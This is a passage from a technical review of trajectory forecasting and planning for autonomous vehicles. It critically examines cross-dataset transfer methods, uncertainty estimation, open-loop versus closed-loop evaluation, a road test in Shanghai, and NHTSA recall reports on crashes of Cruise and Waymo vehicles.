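| Physics-guided model | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| Wayformer | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| AutoBot | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| MTR | 3.24 | 2.13 |

The improvement over Wayformer is 16% in the first test and 4% in the second. The first test seems to be very small, because every miss rate that Zong and colleagues report for reduced versions of their network on nuScenes is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests one vehicle in each of 150 test scenes. With so few vehicles, a miss rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the nearest competitor was seven points behind. The second test covered 20,756 scenes, so its 4% is more reliable.

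In the reduced versions of the network, the minFDE on nuScenes was 2.53 m without the equations, 2.65 m without the map split, and 3.91 m without either. With just one of the two parts, the network was about as accurate as Wayformer. With neither, it was much worse, so much of the apparent benefit of the two parts comes from making up for a weak base network.

A simpler way to build in structure is to use agent-centred coordinates, in which a left turn looks the same whether the car was driving north or east. This avoids failures like those of the highway networks that took absolute position as an input. The networks in Feng and colleagues' matrix still lost accuracy with agent-centred scenes, so the choice of coordinates isn't enough on its own.

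Road-aligned (Frenet) coordinates give a car's distance along the lane and its offset to the side, so a car that keeps its lane has the same coordinates on a bend as on a straight road. In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, by Ye, Zhou and Wang, on the two cities of the first Argoverse dataset. For networks trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Miami, it cut the minFDE by 24% for LaneGCN and 20% for HPNet, an attention network. In the other direction, it cut the minFDE by 3% for LaneGCN but raised it by 5% for HPNet. Scenes in Miami vary more in their numbers of agents and lanes, so networks trained there may have had less to gain.

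### A Bayesian forecast of the destination

Most forecasters that output bell curves give each one a single centre and a single spread, without accounting for uncertainty in those values. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, instead had their network output a probability distribution over possible centres and spreads, and averaged over it. This gives a set of Student's t distributions, which resemble bell curves with heavier tails and so leave more probability for surprising destinations. Another network then predicts the path to each destination.

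In this design, the centres depend on the map and the tracks, but the spreads depend only on the tracks. Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty comes from moving traffic, and that a network that ties it to the road may learn coincidental patterns. This assumption is debatable, since drivers are harder to predict before a fork than in a tunnel.

They tested the network on different road types within the INTERACTION dataset. These are the minFDE values in metres over three seconds:

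| Trained on | Tested at junctions | Tested at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Roundabouts | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| All of INTERACTION | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues compare each network's error in a new setting with its error in the setting where it was trained, and report that the network trained at junctions was only about 10% worse at roundabouts. But its error there was 0.48 m, or 44%, higher than the 1.08 m of a network trained at roundabouts. The network trained at roundabouts showed no such loss at junctions, but the network trained at junctions was a weak reference, since training on the whole dataset roughly halved its error.

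Between datasets, the transfer loss was 0.28 m (26%) from INTERACTION to Argoverse and 0.27 m (42%) from Argoverse to INTERACTION. Lu and colleagues concluded that the transfer to Argoverse was harder, but in metres the two losses are nearly equal. No other network went through either test, so the results don't show whether the Bayesian design helped.

### Different time steps and tracking errors

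Datasets also differ in how they were recorded, and converting them to a common format discards data. Park and colleagues avoided this with a hidden state h that changes continuously instead of in fixed steps:

dh = f(h, t) · dt + g(h, t) · dW

The drift f is a network that learns how the state h evolves. The term dW is random noise, and a second network, g, scales it. A solver can advance h by 0.1 s for one dataset and 0.5 s for another. When a new position arrives, gates like those of an LSTM combine it with h.

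All datasets share the drift network, but each has its own function g, which sets the amount of random noise, because trackers make different errors. Park and colleagues trained g to be small for the recording vehicle's own path, which comes from its positioning system and has no tracking errors, and large for a copy of that path with added noise. At test time, a doubtful track gets more random noise, which keeps the network from relying on its exact positions.

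The first experiment tested how much a second training dataset reduces error on nuScenes, measured as the average error of the best of ten predicted paths. HiVT, an attention network, had an error of 1.05 m when trained on nuScenes alone and 0.97 m with the first Argoverse dataset added. Continuous time lowered the error with both datasets to 0.94 m, and separate noise networks lowered it to 0.91 m. Sharing one noise network between the datasets raised it back to 0.94 m. With WOMD as the second dataset instead, resampling the tracks to matching time steps hardly improved on the original network (0.947 m against 0.950 m), while the full method reached 0.893 m.

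The advantage grew as Park and colleagues removed nuScenes examples from the training data. With none left, their network had an error of 1.26 m and the original HiVT more than 14 m. The 14 m is not a meaningful baseline because Argoverse recordings contain only three seconds of future and the nuScenes test requires six, so the original network had never trained on the last three seconds. It is more informative to compare the 1.26 m with the 1.04 m that the same design achieved after training on nuScenes. The 21% increase is fairly small for a network trained without any data from the test dataset.

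### Self-training in a new city

Self-training uses scenes from the new city without their recorded futures. The network predicts the futures and then trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. This can reinforce its mistakes, and most of the STraj method is devoted to filtering them out.

STraj first trains on the source city while hiding 10% of the agents and lanes. It tends to hide nearby agents together with distant lanes, or the reverse, so some useful information always remains. The network must reconstruct its internal description of the complete scene, which prepares it for cities with more or fewer agents and lanes.

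It then predicts a path for each agent in the new city and repeats this after every pass through the data. It keeps a prediction as a pseudo-label only if it points in nearly the same direction as an earlier prediction for the same agent and at least one of the two has a high enough confidence score. Pseudo-labels that agree more closely with the earlier prediction get more weight. Another training term makes the network's representations of agents with similar paths more alike, whichever city they come from.

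The table shows the best-of-six minFDE in metres over three seconds. The share removed is the part of the transfer loss that disappeared.

| Transfer | Network | No adaptation | After STraj | Trained in the target city | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami to Pittsburgh | LaneGCN | 2.67 | 2.59 | 1.49 | 7% |
| Miami to Pittsburgh | HPNet | 2.28 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 42% |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | LaneGCN | 4.82 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 60% |
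| Pittsburgh to Miami | HPNet | 3.89 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 65% |

STraj removed between 10% and 78% of the accuracy loss when each network made only one prediction. LaneGCN's improvement in Miami fell from 60% to 10%, so the benefit depends heavily on the measure.

The setting is also somewhat artificial. STraj needs tracks and a map from the new city, but a vehicle that records two seconds of an agent's motion usually records the next three as well, so the true future is already in the data. Pseudo-labels would be useful where tracks often break off, but the experiment doesn't test that case. STraj keeps training on the source city, which should limit forgetting, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the error there after adaptation.

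### Updating the last layer while driving

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, made use of the futures that a vehicle observes. Their network, based on Trajectron++, predicts an agent's next movement y as a set of features Φ times the weights w of the last layer. A Kalman filter then estimates w in the way that it would normally estimate a car's position. With S as the uncertainty about w and N as the noise in the agent's movement, each new observation leads to these steps:

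gain: G = S · Φᵀ · (Φ · S · Φᵀ + N)⁻¹

correct the weights: w′ = w + G · (y − Φ · w)

reduce the uncertainty: S′ = S − G · Φ · S

For example, suppose a network learned from nuScenes, which has two positions a second, that a car at 10 m/s moves 5 m per step. The new dataset has ten positions a second, so the car moves only 1 m per step. Let Φ = 5, w = 1, and S and N both be 0.25. The gain is 0.25 · 5 / 6.5 = 0.19, and the error is 1 − 5 = −4 m. The weight falls to 0.23, and the next prediction is 1.15 m. If the network had estimated the movement to be very unpredictable, with N = 25, the gain would have been only 0.04, which limits how much drivers' random choices change the weights.

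This is meta-learning because the network is trained to adapt. Training runs the filter on recorded tracks and adjusts the rest of the network so that its forecasts are good after the updates.

Ivanovic and colleagues first tested 20 transfers among five pedestrian scenes. The best earlier method had an average error of 0.96 m. Their network averaged 0.63 m without updates and 0.59 m with them, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design.

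The vehicle experiments adapted a network from nuScenes to recordings by the company Lyft in Palo Alto. After 200 examples from the Lyft data, updating only the last layer gave a better likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. Making 100 filter updates to the last layer and then fine-tuning worked better still. Fine-tuning alone also changed the reliability of the network's probabilities unpredictably. When the network adapted to each agent separately, its forecasts overshot at first, fitted better after half a second of observation and clustered tightly around the true path after one second.

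Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the different sampling rates, so this test mainly shows how quickly the filter corrects a difference that engineers already know about. The updates also use only the error in predicting the next step, which carries a lot of information about speed but little about whether drivers in Palo Alto yield when turning left. Forgetting is a minor problem, because the filter changes only the last layer and engineers can keep a copy of the old weights. When the filter adapts to individual agents, it starts afresh for each one.

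### Few transfers and weak baselines

The gains from these methods have been shown on only a few transfers. Zong and colleagues tested two, STraj was tested between two cities, and Ivanovic and colleagues used one pair of vehicle datasets. Feng and colleagues' matrix showed that results depend heavily on the transfer, so a method that does best on one could easily do worse than others on another.

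Weak competitors make the problem worse. Besides Park and colleagues' 14 m baseline, the physics-guided model was compared with APE, a method for unfamiliar data that chooses between a learned and a rule-based forecast. APE's minFDE on nuScenes was 9.21 m, more than three times Wayformer's. Its Brier-minFDE was also 9.21, which is possible only if it gave its best path a probability of 1. APE therefore seems to have been scored on one predicted path, while the other networks were scored on six.

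The objection is fair and justifies more tests, but it doesn't show that the methods fail. Shared formats make such tests easier. *RetroMotion*, for instance, used the UniTraj procedure to also test a network trained on WOMD on V2X-Seq, a dataset with separate vehicle, roadside and combined views. A convincing test of a new design would cover many pairs of training and target datasets and include the same design trained on each target dataset. It would also include ordinary fine-tuning on a few local recordings, a comparison that only Ivanovic and colleagues made. Local data can be hard to beat. In Feng and colleagues' pooling experiment, they eliminated MTR's entire loss of accuracy on Argoverse 2.

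### Uncertainty about the driver and about the model

If adaptation can't fully restore accuracy, the system should at least detect when a forecast is unreliable. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more training data can't remove. For example, a driver at a junction may go straight or turn. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data included too few similar scenes, and more data can reduce it. A planner can handle aleatoric uncertainty by preparing for both paths, but when epistemic uncertainty is high, all the predicted paths may be wrong.

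A single network's forecast mixes uncertainty about what a road user will do with uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar scene. In a 2022 cross-dataset study, for example, Gilles and colleagues used a network to predict a heat map of future positions and measured uncertainty by how spread out the map was. A wide heat map could mean an ordinary junction with several exits or a scene unlike any in training.

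An ensemble can separate them. It consists of several networks trained separately, which tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to disagree elsewhere. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, used the formula

epistemic uncertainty = H(average forecast) − average of H(each network's forecast)

where H is the entropy, −Σ p · ln p for a list of options. If two networks both give "straight" and "left" a probability of one half, their average forecast has an entropy of 0.69 and so does each network's own. The difference is zero, and all the uncertainty is about the driver. If one network is certain of "straight" and the other of "left", the average still has an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own is zero. All the uncertainty is then about the model.

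### Does estimated doubt follow real error?

*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) points out that an uncertainty estimate has no correct value to compare it with. Researchers therefore check whether the estimate is higher when the forecast is less accurate.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured the correlation between total uncertainty and the average error of the best of five predicted trajectories on nuScenes. It was between 0.21 and 0.39 for ensembles of three networks and between 0.15 and 0.27 for single networks. Even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only 15% of the variation in error, so the uncertainty estimate is a weak predictor of the error in any one forecast.

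They then damaged the inputs by reversing or shuffling the agent's history, blanking half of all histories, or deleting three quarters of the lanes. The correlation fell in most cases, but epistemic uncertainty rose. For every kind of damage except blanked histories, its median was above the upper quartile for undamaged scenes. An alarm set at that quartile would flag more than half of the scenes with those kinds of damage, but also a quarter of the undamaged ones. Shuffled tracks are also much more unusual than anything a vehicle would meet in a new city.

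Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, used the Shifts dataset to study real changes of place and weather. They trained a version of HiVT on dry-weather drives in Moscow and added two small modules. The first detects unfamiliar scenes from the 128 numbers in which the network summarises each agent and its surroundings. A mixture of six Gaussians fitted to these numbers gives their density q, and the novelty score is −ln q, so scenes far from the training data have a low density and a high score.

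The score barely distinguished scenes from a new city or in bad weather from ordinary ones. A randomly chosen scene from a new city or bad weather scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one in 56.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 50 to 55% for the other methods tested. This may be partly because the labels record the city and the weather but not whether the traffic itself is unusual.

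The second module, which learns to predict the network's own error, did much better. Wiederer and colleagues tested it by removing test cases in order of predicted error, highest first, and tracking how fast the average error of the remaining cases fell. The area under the resulting curve was 0.232, compared with 0.536 for a random order and 0.190 for a perfect one, so the module achieved 88% of the possible improvement over random order.

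The error-predicting module worked almost as well on unfamiliar data. Random sorting gives an area of half the average error, and a smaller area is better. The module's area was 43% of the random value on ordinary scenes and 44% on scenes from new cities or bad weather. This is good evidence that predicted error can remain useful on new data, though the change in data was mild, with errors only 20% higher than on ordinary scenes. Some of the success may also come from easy distinctions, such as that between parked and moving cars. The module has under 6,000 weights and takes 0.09 ms, whereas an ensemble of five networks would take five times as long as one.

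### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction turns a rough estimate of uncertainty into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Engineers divide each prediction error on held-out examples by the network's estimated spread σ. If 90% of these ratios are below q, the interval for a new forecast is the prediction plus or minus q · σ. This 90% rate holds only if the new data resemble the held-out examples.

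Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, therefore adjusted q after every prediction:

q(new) = q(old) + η · (share of misses so far − 0.1)

The number η sets the step size. If 25% of the true paths have fallen outside their intervals and η is 2, q rises by 0.3 and the intervals widen. If fewer than 10% have fallen outside, the intervals narrow.

The intervals were meant to contain the truth for 90% of forecasts, but did so for 83% of HiVT's, 75% of LaneGCN's and 72% for each of two other networks. With a fixed q, coverage for LaneGCN was only 40%. Huang and colleagues tested on Argoverse's official validation set, which comes from the same two cities as the training data, and did not test a new city or dataset. For coverage with a fixed q to fall that far below the target, the two sets must differ a great deal or something else must have been wrong with the intervals.

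The correction also depends on observing the true path after each forecast. The procedure updates q before the next prediction, but a vehicle that predicts three seconds ahead can't check whether the interval was wide enough until three seconds later.

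## Closed-loop simulation and vehicles on public roads

A vehicle uses forecasts to decide when to brake, wait or pull out. Tests on recordings omit this step. They are open-loop, meaning that the recorded traffic moves the same way whatever a network predicts. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the car. A forecaster with a lower error on recordings does not always lead to better driving.

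### Where accuracy and driving diverge

Some forecast errors affect driving decisions more than others. Suppose the automated vehicle needs a gap of 3.3 seconds to pull out in front of the car, which is 30 m from the junction and approaching at 10 m/s. The car will arrive in 3 seconds, so the vehicle should wait. If a forecast places the car 5 m too far back after 3 seconds, its predicted arrival is after 3.6 seconds, and the vehicle pulls out. If a forecast places the car 5 m too far forward, its predicted arrival is after 2.6 seconds, and the vehicle waits. ADE gives both errors the same weight, and gives that weight to a 5 m error for a car that is driving away as well.

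The automated vehicle also changes the traffic it is trying to predict. If the human driver in the recording waits and an approaching car drives through at a steady 10 m/s, a constant-speed forecast for that car has no error. If the automated vehicle pulls out instead, the other driver brakes and the same forecast is wrong.

Forecasts also take time to compute. If a network needs 0.2 seconds, a car approaching at 10 m/s moves 2 m before the planner receives the result. The delay grows if the planner requests a new forecast for each of many possible actions.

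### Eight forecasters in a simulator

Tran, Wu and colleagues tried to measure these effects in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They trained forecasters on traffic from SUMMIT, a simulator with real street maps, and measured their errors on held-out recordings from it. They then used eight of the forecasters to supply predictions to a simulated car, which made 50 drives with each one among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The driving score averaged three rescaled quantities: how often another road user came within 1 m, the car's average speed, and how abruptly its acceleration changed.

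The experiment was repeated with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO is simple and avoids collisions using a single predicted path for each agent. DESPOT evaluates many possible futures and accounts for how other agents would respond to the car.

Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between forecasters' average error on recordings and their driving scores. The correlation would be close to −1 if lower error meant better driving. With DESPOT, forecasters with larger errors tended to have better driving scores. The correlation was much stronger when error was measured during the simulated drives, where the other agents reacted to the car. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between error and driving score with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to the difference between recorded and interactive traffic.

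The paper's table lists changes in the correlation, and the total change appears to be the distance to a perfect −1. If so, measuring error during the drives moved the correlation from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight forecasters, a correlation must be at least 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so only the −0.77 is significant.

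The percentages are not shares of a whole either, because with RVO, scoring the best of several predicted paths also closed 70% of the gap, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Counting only the agents that could affect the car's plan closed 17% of the gap with RVO and 12% with DESPOT, so errors on irrelevant agents mattered less in this test.

Prediction error during the simulated drives also has drawbacks as a replacement for error on recordings. A car that brakes erratically makes the traffic around it harder to predict, so bad driving may cause some of the error. A team that has already built the simulation can measure the driving directly instead.

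Tran and colleagues tested the effect of computing time by slowing the simulated world, which gave the forecasters and DESPOT more time for each decision. The table lists the driving scores for six of the eight methods.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | World at real speed | World at 1/10 speed | World at 1/30 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
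| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (attention) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the simulation ran in real time, the two simplest methods drove best by a wide margin. The LSTM made up most of the difference when it had enough time to compute, but neither network that uses a map beat constant velocity, even at one-thirtieth speed. Hardware faster than the 2019-era graphics cards in this experiment would reduce the disadvantage of slow computation. The map-based networks' failure to beat constant velocity even at the slower speed may be specific to SUMMIT, where a programmed motion model controls the other agents.

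### Open-loop and closed-loop scores for planners

More studies have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of planners. In these studies, the open-loop error is the distance between the path the planner chose for its own vehicle and the path the human driver took, so it does not measure the accuracy of forecasts of other road users.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, each simulated for 15 seconds. Scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

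Their rule-based baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, which follows the centre of a lane and sets the acceleration by a formula:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the target gap, and a and δ are constants. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 15 m, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 30 m and brakes at 0.76 m/s² if it is 12 m.

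| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replay the recording | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (image network) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (attention network) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (small network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and small network) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Apart from PDM-Hybrid, the planners that came closest to the human path drove worst. In one example, the Intelligent Driver Model drove safely but took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

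PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without the car driving any better. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of an eight-second plan, so Dauner and colleagues let a small network change only the later part of PDM-Closed's plan. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. When the network could also change the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell to 58.

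PDM-Closed generates 15 possible paths, simulates each against constant-velocity forecasts of other road users, and picks the best. Removing the forecasts lowered its score with reacting traffic from 92 to 86 out of 100, so better forecasts could add at most eight points to the original score. The simulated traffic probably favours simple forecasts, because the reacting cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the centre of their lane. The other version of the simulation is also flawed, because its cars replay a recording and ignore the automated vehicle.

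For seven newer planners, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop distance errors with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The closed-loop score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. Neither is statistically significant with seven planners. UniAD had the lowest distance error, 0.73 m, and a closed-loop score of 38, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and a score of 66.

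A different open-loop measure did much better. NAVSIM scores planned paths with the formula

score = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

where NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. For eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90. Progress alone reached 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45, probably because all eight planners already scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions.

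The exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight but came third on the NAVSIM score and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. An open-loop score can therefore be useful if it measures what makes driving good or bad instead of distance from a human's path. The correlation of 0.90 is still weak evidence, because it comes from eight planners, and newer designs tend to be better at everything, so almost any two sensible scores will correlate.

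These studies compared different designs, unlike Waymo's scaling experiments, in which forecasting loss and closed-loop failures fell together.

### Driving on another dataset

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, measured transfer in closed loop. They trained driving networks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They used five algorithms, each with and without a module that predicts how soon the next collision or road departure will happen, which gave ten versions. Each version trained on 5,000 scenarios from WOMD or the Boston part of nuPlan, then drove 1,000 scenarios from each dataset in the same simulator. The table shows averages over the ten versions.

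| Trained on | Tested on | Reached the destination | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOMD | WOMD | 84.7% | 18.3% |
| nuPlan | WOMD | 72.1% | 30.0% |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 74.7% | 18.5% |
| WOMD | nuPlan | 68.0% | 11.8% |

Training on nuPlan and testing on WOMD lowered the share of completed drives by 12.6 points on average, while the reverse lowered it by 6.7 points. The networks trained on WOMD even left the road less often in nuPlan than those trained on nuPlan. WOMD was also the better training set in Feng and colleagues' matrix of forecasting errors, so the open-loop and closed-loop results agree here. Keswani and Bhattacharyya credit WOMD's greater variety, although all the nuPlan scenes came from one city, which made that dataset less varied than it could have been. The effect of training on WOMD instead of nuPlan also differed widely between versions of the networks. One version's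 share of completed nuPlan drives fell from 85% to 56%, while another's rose from 78% to 83%.

Some planners from 2026, known as world-action models, learn from video to predict how the whole scene will change, instead of forecasting each agent separately. They plan the vehicle's own path from the same internal description of the scene. *GeoWAM* (Lu, Ye and colleagues at Uber's AV Labs, 2026) predicts the scene's future three-dimensional shape. *EponaX* (Horizon Robotics World Model Team, 2026), trained on about 35,000 hours of driving, predicts appearance, depth and object types up to 20 seconds ahead. Both teams then trained their networks on NAVSIM and tested them on nuScenes without any training there.

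| Planner | Trained on nuScenes | Average error over 1, 2 and 3 s (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | Yes | 1.03 | 0.31% |
| PWM | No | 3.99 | 0.36% |
| DriveVLA-W0 | No | 1.43 | 0.77% |
| GeoWAM | No | 1.28 | 0.24% |
| GeoWAM, 832 more hours of video | No | 0.89 | 0.12% |
| EponaX | No | 0.85 | 0.05% |

The best zero-shot planners beat UniAD, which was trained on nuScenes. This is impressive compared with the forecasters in Feng and colleagues' matrix, all of which lost accuracy on a new dataset, but UniAD is an older design trained on far less data. The transfer loss cannot be calculated because neither team trained its own network on nuScenes. NAVSIM also takes its scenes from nuPlan, which shares Boston and Singapore with nuScenes, so the new dataset did not take the planners to new cities.

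The test is open-loop, since the planned path does not affect the recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a small network could match the best planners on nuScenes using only the vehicle's own speed and acceleration. The collision rates are also based on few events. The 150 validation scenes contain about 6,000 labelled moments, so a rate of 0.12% is about seven predicted collisions and 0.05% is about three.

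### A road test in Shanghai

The Horizon team also tested its planner in a car, with a safety driver, on four routes of about 20 km in Shanghai. Over twelve laps, or about 240 km, the driver intervened 64 times, once every 3.7 km. The team classed 12 of these interventions as safety-related. Most of the others concerned traffic lights or choosing the wrong lane for the route. The abstract gives a rate of 3 to 5 safety-related interventions per 100 km, but the rate on one route was 10.3. The overall rate was 5, but with only 12 events, the true rate could easily be as low as 2.6 or as high as 9.

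The comparisons between versions of the planner are more informative. Each version drove one lap of the same 20 km route.

| Version | NAVSIM score | Score on a harder NAVSIM test | Driver interventions in one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the car's current action as an input | 90.2 | 40.8 | 8 |
| With the car's current action as an input | 90.7 | 39.1 | 63 |
| Planner reads all 28 layers of the network | 90.3 | 40.3 | 9 |
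| Planner reads only the last layer | 90.2 | 39.8 | 76 |

The version that received the current action as an input scored slightly higher on the standard benchmark than the version without it, but needed eight times as many interventions. According to the team, it tended to continue what it was doing when the traffic changed. It moved off properly at 13% of opportunities, such as a light turning green, compared with 92% for the other version. Recorded drivers mostly keep doing the same thing from one moment to the next, so a network that copies the current action scores well on recordings. Dauner and colleagues suggested that PlanCNN drives well for a similar reason, because it does not receive the vehicle's own speed or acceleration.

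The harder NAVSIM test ranked both pairs correctly, but a gap of half a point was too small to predict the difference between 9 and 76 interventions. Each version drove only one lap, and traffic varied between laps, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Training the model to predict the scene further ahead also seemed to help on the road. A version trained to predict one second ahead needed 23 interventions on the same route, while one trained to predict up to 20 seconds ahead needed five.

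### Crashes that companies traced to wrong predictions

Vehicles without a safety driver have also crashed after wrong predictions. Companies have described some of these cases in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. When a company recalls driving software, it has usually already updated its vehicles, and the number of vehicles recalled includes all those that ran the software, not only those that failed.

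On June 3, 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard. The oncoming car went straight and hit the right rear side of the Cruise car. The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise stopped making such left turns and reduced its operating area, then gradually reintroduced the turns after a software update on July 6. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

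The crash is a real example of the junction problem, in which a car may turn or go straight. Cruise argued that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and most drivers in it would have turned right. Map information improves forecasts on average, but it can mislead when a driver ignores the markings. Cruise also reported that this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 similar driverless left turns. One crash in that many turns is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 22,000 to one in 5 million.

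In the second case, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise says the software first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, but the software kept predicting that the front was moving forward and that the rear would move with it, even as the bus slowed. The car braked too late. Cruise told The Robot Report, a trade news site, that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

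Cruise updated the software two days later and recalled 300 vehicles. It knew of no other collision from the same fault, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. A car that relied only on the visible rear section would have measured the braking directly. The failure came from how the software combined a prediction for a hidden object with observations of a visible one, which a benchmark that supplies complete, corrected tracks does not test.

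Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated its vehicles between December 20 and January 12, and the recall covered 444 of them.

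Waymo did not explain in its filing why the prediction was wrong. The software may have assumed ordinary vehicle motion, an assumption that holds in every city but can fail for an unusual vehicle. The bicycle model, which many forecasters use to rule out impossible paths, cannot represent a car that moves persistently at an angle to its own wheels. The second collision also points to a risk specific to fleets, since cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake. Two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently.

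Each case shows that a particular failure can happen, and the companies' accounts link it to prediction. None of the filings describes the forecaster in enough detail to tell whether a neural network or hand-written rules failed. They also leave out the many wrong forecasts after which the vehicle avoids a collision by braking in time, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

These cases also provide no evidence about new cities, because Cruise already operated in San Francisco and Waymo in Phoenix, and only the behaviour of a single road user was unfamiliar. To measure transfer on public roads, an operator would have to publish its rate of interventions or crashes in a new city before and after retraining on local data, along with the same software's rate in a city where it had already trained.
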